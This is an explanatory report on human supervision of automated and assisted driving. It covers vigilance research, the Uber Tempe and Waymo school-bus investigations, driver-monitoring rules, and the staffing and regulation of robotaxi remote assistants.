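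Watching for a rare event is tiring even when nothing else competes for attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 per cent in the second, after which the miss rate changed little. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) found that people supervising a simulated car also detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute drive went on.

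Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect a person who is fully awake. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with instruments to monitor. Some also had an automated aid that usually, but not always, alerted them to important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. The instruments showed both groups the same information, but those with the aid had come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

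Driving encourages both problems. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous error every 5,000 km, and a commuter drives 15,000 km a year at an average of 50 km/h. The commuter supervises the car for 300 hours a year and has to intervene three times. If the commuter has 3.4 seconds to respond to each error, supervision matters for about ten seconds out of more than a million.

UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that the better a system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. Improving driver assistance can therefore make it more dangerous, as critics sometimes argue, but it takes a large drop in attention. If a system makes one error every 5,000 km and its driver fails to correct 5 per cent of them, there are 10 collisions per million kilometres. If the system becomes ten times more reliable and the driver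 fails to correct 28 per cent, there are 5.6. The driver would have to miss half of all errors to cancel the improvement. The danger is greater if drivers also start using the better system on roads where it makes more errors.

### The operator and the company at Tempe

Uber's car in Tempe gave its operator no sign of its error until it was too late. As the first section described, its software kept reclassifying the woman, discarded her earlier positions each time and then delayed braking for a second. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also describes the crash from the operator's perspective.

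The car was on its second loop of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. If the operator could have seen the woman as early as the radar detected her, and the car could brake at 7 m/s², the operator had about 4.2 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. That is more than the 3.4 seconds in the motorway example because the car was travelling at only about 45 mph. The operator spent that time looking down at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

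Investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication, inexperience and ignorance of how the system worked. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Companies should therefore expect such distraction and plan for it. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective ways to control it, and listed this failure and the company's poor supervision of operators as contributing factors.

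Uber installed a tablet for operators to monitor the system, then removed the second operator from the car. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the task less complex, but found that the remaining operator had more to do and that the car had lost a layer of protection. A second person can point out a hazard or tell a colleague to stop using a phone.

A camera facing the operator recorded her looking away for extended periods throughout the trip. Uber could have used such recordings to identify inattentive operators and retrain or replace them before anyone was hurt, but it rarely reviewed them. After the crash, it put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring attentiveness in real time. It also kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched on while the ADS was driving, so the car still had a safeguard if the operator missed a hazard.

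The software depended on the operator to take over in emergencies beyond its own braking limits, but it did not alert her when one occurred. A developer can rely on a person as a backup only if it warns them in time or makes sure they are already watching.

### The investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving are both driver-assistance systems, despite the latter's name, so the driver has to supervise them at all times. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped on the road.

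NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed this investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Investigators had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, it was visible for at least five seconds. At 100 km/h, a driver who can see a hazard for five seconds has about three seconds to react before having to brake hard, so many of these drivers probably had enough time but were not paying attention or did not realize that the car would not stop.

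NHTSA cannot tell from these figures how well drivers supervise Autopilot, because the files contain only failures. A driver who brakes in time for a parked fire engine does not appear in them. To estimate the share of errors that drivers catch, NHTSA would also need records of successful interventions, which only the manufacturer can collect.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update that added warnings and checks on the driver. When NHTSA closed its original inquiry, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued after the update, and drivers could reverse part of it themselves, which made it a weaker remedy for inattention.

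In October 2024, NHTSA began to investigate Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. The agency mainly sought to determine whether the system can detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately. In October 2025, it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into reports that the system had broken traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

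Low sun dazzles drivers as well as cameras, but a driver is most useful as a backup when their eyes fail in different conditions from the car's sensors. Suppose a driver misses 5 per cent of pedestrians overall but 40 per cent in glare. If the camera fails mainly in glare, the driver will probably miss far more than 5 per cent of the pedestrians it misses. A camera-based system should therefore slow down or warn early when its view gets worse, without waiting for the driver to notice.

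### What driver monitoring measures

Regulation 171 requires driver-assistance systems to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A sensor checks whether the driver is holding the steering wheel, and a camera tracks where the driver's gaze or head is directed. When the driver looks away from the areas that matter for driving, the system must respond in stages. The table gives the latest permitted time for each stage above 10 km/h and the distance a car covers by then at 100 km/h.

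| Time looking away | What the system must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 s | Give a stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take direct control | 361 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 500 m |

These limits are far too long to protect a driver from a perception error during a single glance. A driver who looks away just as an obstacle appears at 150 metres could receive the first warning 11 metres before hitting it. The operator at Tempe looked down for about five seconds, so a monitor that used the full time allowed would have warned her about when she looked up.

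Monitoring can still change drivers' behaviour earlier in a trip. UNECE requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances away from the road, for example by warning sooner. They must also lock drivers out of the system until the car is next started if prolonged inattention has caused more than one emergency stop. The Tempe operator had been looking away throughout the trip, so rules like these might have interrupted this several minutes before the crash.

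Drivers can quite easily register as attentive on the sensors. After looking away, a driver must look back at the road for a minimum of 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again, and a car at 100 km/h travels less than six metres in that time. The driver can direct their eyes at the road that quickly but can hardly work out whether the car ahead is stationary. The regulation requires manufacturers to adapt the minimum to the situation, so a good system would require a longer look.

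A more basic limit is that gaze and hand sensors measure attention but not understanding. UNECE states in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. The drivers who crashed in the experiment by Victor and colleagues would have passed both gaze and hand checks until impact. EU rules on distraction warnings, in a text published by the Council of the European Union, also rely on monitoring whether the driver's gaze falls within defined areas.

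Many cars on the road do less to keep drivers attentive than the technology allows. In March 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings covered how well each system monitored drivers, how it warned them and what it did if they failed to respond.

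A manufacturer could get closer to measuring understanding by observing drivers in traffic. If a driver regularly touches the brake before the car reacts to a pedestrian approaching the kerb, they are probably following the scene. If they never act before the car in hundreds of such situations, they may be relying on it completely. This evidence is indirect, and a driver may also hold back because they correctly expect the car to cope. But it addresses the right question, which is what the driver would do if the car did nothing.

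### Wider use of driver assistance in 2026

The UN allowed driver assistance to do more while these limits remained. According to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), governments adopted new amendments to Regulation 171 in June. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the amendments let a car begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver may take both hands off the wheel on motorways, but must hold it on other roads, including city streets.

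The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that the driver remains fully responsible while the car takes over more of the work. It also argues that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act, which fits the test-track evidence. The amendments do strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authority. This should provide better evidence, but only after drivers have begun using the new functions.

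UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each stage was meant to add new uses, not to correct safety problems in the previous one. That reply explains why the text changed so often, but not whether the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system would bring driver assistance too close to an automated driving system (ADS).

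Norway's concern relates to perception. A driver who chooses to overtake has usually checked the next lane before the car moves, but when the system initiates the manoeuvre, the driver has to check whether it is safe after learning about it. UNECE's original text specifies at least three seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre where possible. With three seconds' notice at 130 km/h, a driver who spends two seconds finding the correct mirror has one second left to judge the speed of a car approaching from behind.

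A further proposal, still under review in May 2026, would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a version from OICA, the carmakers' international association, which defined such roads as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between the directions of traffic, and no junctions or marked crossings. Pedestrians and cyclists could still legally use them. A cyclist on such a road at dusk is a rare and difficult case for a detector, and a hands-off driver has even less reason to expect one.

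### Defining a "suitably engaged" user

Under Regulation 185, the UN's new regulation for automated driving systems, the user does not have to supervise, so the system must determine whether they are ready before it hands over control. GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the regulation's expected date of entry into force. The regulation calls a ready user "suitably engaged", and governments were already proposing changes to that definition in autumn 2026.

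It is difficult to decide where the user should look. Someone about to take control on a motorway needs to check the mirrors as well as the road ahead. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, divided the relevant area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and noted that looking at only one zone might be enough in some situations. Regulation 171 does not count looking at the instrument panel as attentive. On a loose reading of the proposal, a fallback user could therefore count as attentive while looking only at the instrument display, although a driver using driver assistance would not.

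In late September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC proposed a stricter definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. The proposal would also allow the user's gaze to move between several relevant areas instead of staying on one. The condition on physical position would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel, which a person can do while reclining or facing sideways.

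Requiring an appropriate response is the most useful change because the user must act. A user can look at the windscreen without understanding the traffic, but slowing down for a queue ahead shows some understanding of it. The requirement adds little if pressing a button counts as an appropriate response. A better test would require a response that fits the situation, such as holding the car steady in its lane for several seconds while the system is still ready to help.

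The same group submitted proposals for the handover itself:

- The car would signal the handover visually and with sound or vibration until it ended, and strengthen the warning if the user did not respond.
- Films or other activities that the car provides only during automated driving would stop at the start of the handover.
- The ADS would reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the car became unsafe.
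- If the time ran out before the user was suitably engaged, the ADS would keep control and bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

The last two would correct a serious weakness in a simple handover, in which the system withdraws at a fixed time whether or not anyone is driving. They make the slow drivers in the takeover studies much less dangerous, because if the system keeps driving safely, a user who needs 15 seconds to take over causes an unnecessary stop at worst.

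Under another proposal, when a user asks to take over from some ADS functions, the system would begin the handover only if it classified the user as available. This protects a half-asleep user who presses a button by mistake. It would be a poor rule for someone who has just seen a pedestrian that the ADS has missed, so a firm press on the brake should take effect immediately, regardless of the system's assessment of the user's gaze.

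All these protections begin when the ADS starts a handover or the user asks to drive. They make those takeovers safer, but an undetected perception error does not trigger a handover. Regulators can reduce the risk from such errors only through requirements on the system itself.

### The case for a driver

The best argument for driver supervision is that people fail for different reasons from a perception module. A driver who looks up and sees a woman in a wheelchair in the road will recognise her, even if the module and every runtime monitor miss her because their networks were trained on the same labels, which left out wheelchair users. Drivers can also use knowledge that few systems have, such as that a child may follow a ball into the street.

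Test programmes also provide evidence that trained people catch real errors. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes more than six million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, almost all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. For each time an operator took over, the company also simulated what would have happened if they had not, and found 29 more collisions or contacts. On these figures, the operators prevented 29 out of 47, or about 62 per cent.

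Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, so the exact share is uncertain. The share also understates the operators' skill in one respect, because they probably could not have prevented some of the 18 contacts, such as any in which another car hit a stationary one from behind. The results still show that supervision can work over millions of miles. The Tempe crash does not contradict them, because the operator was not watching the road.

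The companies that run such programmes can select and train operators, limit their shifts, put two people in a car, watch for inattention in real time, and tell operators about errors the system made the day before. A private driver has none of this support, and may have learned about the system from an advertisement. Results from professional operators therefore support using them in testing, but are weak evidence that customers will supervise equally well.

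Oversight by a private driver can still be useful. If customers corrected 72 per cent of dangerous errors, as the participants on the test track did, collisions from such errors would fall by the same proportion. Manufacturers should not give up a reduction that large. But even at that correction rate, a perception module that makes one dangerous error every 5,000 km would cause a collision about every 18,000 km, so it needs to be much better before anyone relies on a driver to make it safe.

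## Oversight by remote assistants

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to brake if it fails to detect a pedestrian. The nearest person who can influence the car may be a remote assistant in another state who is helping a different car. What the assistant can do about a perception error depends on the kind of remote support the company has set up and on whether the car sends a request for help.

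### Four kinds of remote support

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom sorted the many terms in use into four categories in a paper of 5 October 2026 for the UN working group on automated driving systems. The table's last column adds what each could do about a perception error.

| Kind | What the distant person does | Use against a perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving features until someone lifts the ban | Prevents a repeat once people know of the error |
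| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | May reveal a pattern, such as many cars stopping at one junction |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the ADS keeps driving | Can resolve a doubt that the car has reported |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | Can steer around something the car has misjudged |

The UN rules need definitions of remote functions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft text in April and found a definition only for remote termination. The UK wants governments to agree on the categories first, without new requirements. Later they might add rules on what an automated driving system must do when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

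Definitions matter because a law about remote drivers does not bind a company whose staff only give advice. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies whether their staff drive vehicles remotely or only give advice, and his office published the replies. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, is a clear case of remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck.

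Tesla, by contrast, said in its reply that its staff in Austin and Palo Alto can drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Its reason is that a car stuck in a bad place would otherwise have to wait for a field worker or the emergency services.

Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. Waymo also says that nobody has used the tool outside training. A regulator could reasonably class it as remote driving because, even at 2 mph, a person who chooses when the car moves and how far its wheels turn is performing much of the driving task.

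### From the car's doubt to its decision

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The perception module detects the van, but the software cannot determine whether it is parked or waiting in traffic. The car stops and sends a help request to a remote assistant.

When a Waymo car requests help, software passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The request may be for information about the scene or for a path around an obstacle. Motional, another robotaxi developer, uses the same principle, but its cars also send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. This saves time but encourages automation bias, because agreeing with a plan takes less effort than looking for a flaw in it.

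The assistant then looks at images from the car. Motional's staff can access only the exterior cameras and sensors. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the tool also shows what the ADS has detected and the actions it has planned. The assistant checks that the van's driver has gone and suggests a path around the van.

Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". If that is six seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second moves 30 metres before the answer arrives. The answer is therefore based on a scene that has already changed, and the ADS has to check the path again before it moves. Waymo cites a recorded example in which a car waited to take a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross the route.

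All seven companies base their safety argument on this final check. It works well when a remote assistant suggests a path, because the ADS can compare the path with every object it detects. It works much less well when the assistant supplies a fact that the ADS could not determine itself. For example, if the software could not decide whether a van was parked, it has little information with which to detect a wrong answer.

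Network delay matters less in remote assistance than the public debate suggests. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Using a centre abroad therefore adds a tenth of a second in each direction to an exchange that takes several seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. In remote driving, delay directly affects the car's movement. At Tesla's maximum of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

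### Errors the car does not suspect

The car requests help only when its system registers uncertainty, so remote assistants cannot correct errors that occur without it. For example, if a network has learned to treat wheelchair users as background, the car sends no request when it approaches a person in a wheelchair. An assistant would have recognised the person at once, but is helping another car and doesn't see the scene.

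According to Waymo's reply, its assistants do not watch cars to spot when they should intervene, and the company does not design requests to help avoid collisions in real time. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. As is usual, the remote assistant's reported actions all came after the collision. The assistant called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

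Having people watch every car remotely and continuously would bring back the problems of supervising from the driver's seat and add a delay. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres before it starts to brake if images take 0.15 seconds to arrive, the watcher needs 1.5 seconds to react and the command takes another 0.15 seconds.

If cars requested help at a lower level of uncertainty, they would report more of the errors that produce weak warning signs. They would still not report the missed wheelchair user, and the company would need more assistants.

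Engineers can use a car's requests for help to find out what confuses its perception module or planner. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects, the share fell to about 6 per cent. Motional also uses the paths that its assistants have reviewed as training data. These records contain only situations in which a car asked for help.

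### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff. Delays are one-way.

| Company | Where assistants work | Network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
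| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, but has a 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 ms | No |

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and talks to the police, works entirely in the United States.

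Waymo's overseas assistants need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, and Markey's office regards this as a serious risk. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Representative Carter also asked the US Transportation Department to investigate the arrangement. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules and retrains all its assistants every six months. A licence from either country is a weak test for this job, because an assistant has to read a school bus's signals from a camera image, which no driving examination covers. A better test would measure how often each assistant answers recorded questions correctly.

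Companies train their remote assistants in different ways. Motional's program takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, tests trainees in simulation and then has them work with real vehicles, first away from public roads and later under supervision in traffic. Waymo requires a separate certificate for each type of request. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws the certificate for that type until the assistant has retrained.

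Working conditions differ even more. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict, because an assistant who takes longer to look at an unclear image will score worse on handling time.

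None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. May Mobility argued that the figures would mislead because companies count sessions differently. Waymo called the number a trade secret and immaterial, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. The second reason is a fair objection to publishing the raw count, but Waymo could instead publish how many answers per thousand miles changed what the car did. Markey had also asked for the proportion of such sessions.

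The published figures give outsiders only a loose upper limit on how often assistants answer requests. If 70 assistants worked without pause and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so that would be about one answer every three miles. The real rate could be a hundred times lower. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey also mentions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day. One person's account from five years ago is not enough to establish the current rate, and he may not have been counting the same kind of event that the company counts in its public reports.

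### How many assistants a fleet needs

The request rate determines whether 70 assistants are plenty or far too few. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If *N* is the number of cars, *r* the requests per car per hour and *s* the seconds per request, the average number of busy assistants is

*A* = *N* × *r* × *s* / 3,600 = 3,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 = 25.

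A company with exactly 25 assistants on duty would soon have a growing queue, because requests do not arrive evenly. In the standard model of a call centre, in which requests arrive independently and their length varies at random, about a quarter of the cars would have to wait with 30 assistants on duty, and about 4 per cent with 35.

If every car sends six requests an hour, the average rises to 150. Seventy assistants can answer only 8,400 requests an hour, enough to keep 1,400 cars moving. If cars stop until they get an answer, the other 1,600, more than half the fleet, are blocking the road at any moment, and each request takes more than 11 minutes. This happens even though no car has a fault and every assistant is working at full speed.

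Requests could rise sixfold across a fleet if the cars all encountered the same problem at once. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025, mentioned in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026), caused such a surge. Traffic lights went out in much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and that so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed.

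A power cut in one city can overload a shared pool of assistants. If 1,000 of the 3,000 cars each sent ten requests an hour and the rest still sent one, the fleet would need 100 assistants on average. Cars in cities with working traffic lights would then have to wait for help as well.

Zoox monitors how busy its remote assistants are and says it will, if needed, call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Reducing the fleet helps only if the company does it before the cars get stuck. A better remedy for a blackout is to change the software so that a car that has correctly detected a dark traffic light can cross without contacting an assistant, once enough tests have shown that it does so safely.

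Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the road. A fleet can still bring a city's traffic to a halt even if every vehicle meets such a requirement. The safety case should therefore also cover hundreds of cars stopping in the same district when a fire engine has to get through.

### The school-bus cases

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation of how Waymo's cars behave around such buses. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* traces the evaluation to a media report of a Waymo car passing one in Atlanta. Officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 more cases since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped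 school buses in new incidents* (2026).

On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. On the morning of 12 January 2026, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin while the bus was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

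A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, in daylight and clear weather. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

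The assistant's wrong answer contributed in the sense that the car stayed stopped until the answer arrived. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it may also fault the wording of the question, the images the assistant had, or software that let one answer outweigh what the car had detected. The NTSB's account describes only this exchange, so it is unknown whether assistants played any part in the 19 earlier cases.

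Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether network delay had made the images out of date. The assistant was in Michigan, at one of Waymo's American centres, which makes both explanations unlikely. A delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter because the bus had its stop arms out throughout the exchange. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally.

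Waymo's safeguard against bad advice did not help in this case. The road past the bus may well have been clear, so a check for objects in the car's path would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out from behind the bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait. The car had responded correctly before it asked a person for help, and the person's advice made the outcome worse.

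The case also shows the limits of a software recall. Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety practices, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. Since the car did stop on 12 January, part of the remedy had to address the assistants and how the software used their answers. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further illegal passing in Austin on 25 March.

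### Rules on remote staff

Germany's Road Traffic Act has defined the remote role since 2021. It requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue on its own, it must propose a manoeuvre and give the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If a manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. As in the companies' designs, this check can fail if the ADS misjudges the danger.

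The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward Markey's office found in February 2026 that only Florida required remote operators to be in the country. In March Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, network delay and reporting. NHTSA instead plans to add a chapter on remote assistance to its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

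California went further with Senate Bill 1246, which became Chapter 1021 of the Statutes of 2026 on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2028 and requires companies to have capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may occur at once. Moon reports that companies face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

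An early, stricter version of the bill required remote assistants, as well as remote drivers, to hold a California driving licence, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Dave Cortese. It also required one such person for every three vehicles, though in May the California Legislature was considering relaxing this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second.

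Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars ask for help. The staffing example supports this objection, since 600 assistants would be idle 96 per cent of the time if each car asked once an hour, but would be too few if each asked 30 times an hour. A requirement based on simultaneous sessions is better because it addresses peak demand. But to enforce it, the state must know the request rate in conditions such as a blackout, and companies have so far kept even their ordinary rates secret.

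The rule on location also became narrower. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a requirement that remote drivers work in the United States and hold an American licence. An analysis by the California State Assembly defines remote assistance separately, as information or advice that does not include remote driving, so the rule would not cover Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. Tesla already keeps its remote drivers in the United States. Judging by the letters, this part of the law may therefore require no changes from any of the seven companies.

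CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) describes an older California law under which police officers and firefighters must be able to reach, within 30 seconds, a remote human operator who can immobilise or move the car. This lets someone beside the car report something its sensors have missed. In a blackout, the 30-second limit can be met only if the company keeps separate staff for these calls, because a call that joined the queue in the staffing example would wait more than 11 minutes.

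### Advice or a safety-critical task

The companies argue that the ADS always stays responsible for driving, so an assistant's error or absence cannot make the car unsafe. This argument is largely convincing for collisions, because the car brakes without waiting for a person and can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist. Treating assistants as drivers would also give a false impression of safety, because they cannot see most of what the cars do.

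Critics reply that remote assistants have real power over the cars, and the school-bus case supports them. A stationary car drove past children boarding a bus after an assistant in Michigan gave it a one-word answer. Whether a task is safety-critical should depend on what happens when the person gets it wrong, not on what the company calls the job. An assistant's answer is advice if another safeguard would catch a mistake, as when the assistant suggests a path through a cyclist the car has detected. But if the car acts on an answer it cannot check, the assistant is performing a safety-critical task and needs the training, working conditions and supervision that such a task requires.

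In a large fleet, even very good remote assistants regularly give wrong answers. If 3,000 cars each receive one answer an hour and 99.9 per cent of the answers are right, the fleet receives three wrong answers an hour on average. Most would be harmless, such as a mistaken report that the back seat is clean, so a company can concentrate on the few types of answer that release a car from a stop required by law.

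For those answers, the car could ask two assistants separately and stay put unless they agree. Two people can still make the same mistake, for example if glare hides a bus's red lights in both their images. The car could reduce this risk by sending several seconds of video, and by not moving while its own cameras still detect an extended stop arm. A needless wait would do little harm, since a school bus usually leaves within a minute or two.

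## Oversight of the fleet by manufacturers and regulators

A remote assistant deals with one car's question at a time. If seven cars make the same mistake on one day, only someone who compares their records will notice the pattern. This is usually a safety team at the manufacturer, which has weeks rather than seconds to respond and can change the network, the map and the list of roads the cars may use. A regulator can restrict or penalise the company, but it depends on the company for most of its information.

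In the spring of 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The company updated their software, but the cars did it again in the autumn, and Waymo had to correct the fault a second time.

### From an incident to a corrected fleet

| Step | Who controls it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Record an event | Manufacturer | Passengers' videos, police accounts, crash reports |
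| Recognise a pattern | Manufacturer; a regulator that receives reports | Similar cases in public data |
| Find the cause | Manufacturer | A sentence or two in a recall report |
| Restrict operation | Manufacturer or permit authority | Roads or cities that the cars no longer serve |
| Retrain or change software | Manufacturer | A short description of the change |
| Test the change | Manufacturer | Usually nothing |
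| Release it | Manufacturer; permit authority, if it has imposed a restriction | Dates and number of vehicles |
| Check that it worked | Manufacturer; a regulator that investigates | New incidents |

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and then remedy it. This is legally a recall even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update. NHTSA does not approve the remedy in advance, but it can investigate whether the remedy worked and demand records that the public never sees. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for example, NHTSA told Waymo that it would look for incidents similar to the school-bus case that had prompted the inquiry.

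California has more direct power because driverless cars need a state permit there. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment (public service). According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies may test with a driver and six without. The DMV's main sanction used to be suspending a permit, but rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it place narrower restrictions on a fleet, such as barring its cars from one type of road.

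### The incursions of April and May

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, knowing that roadworks would be difficult. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph.

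According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone on 11 April, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

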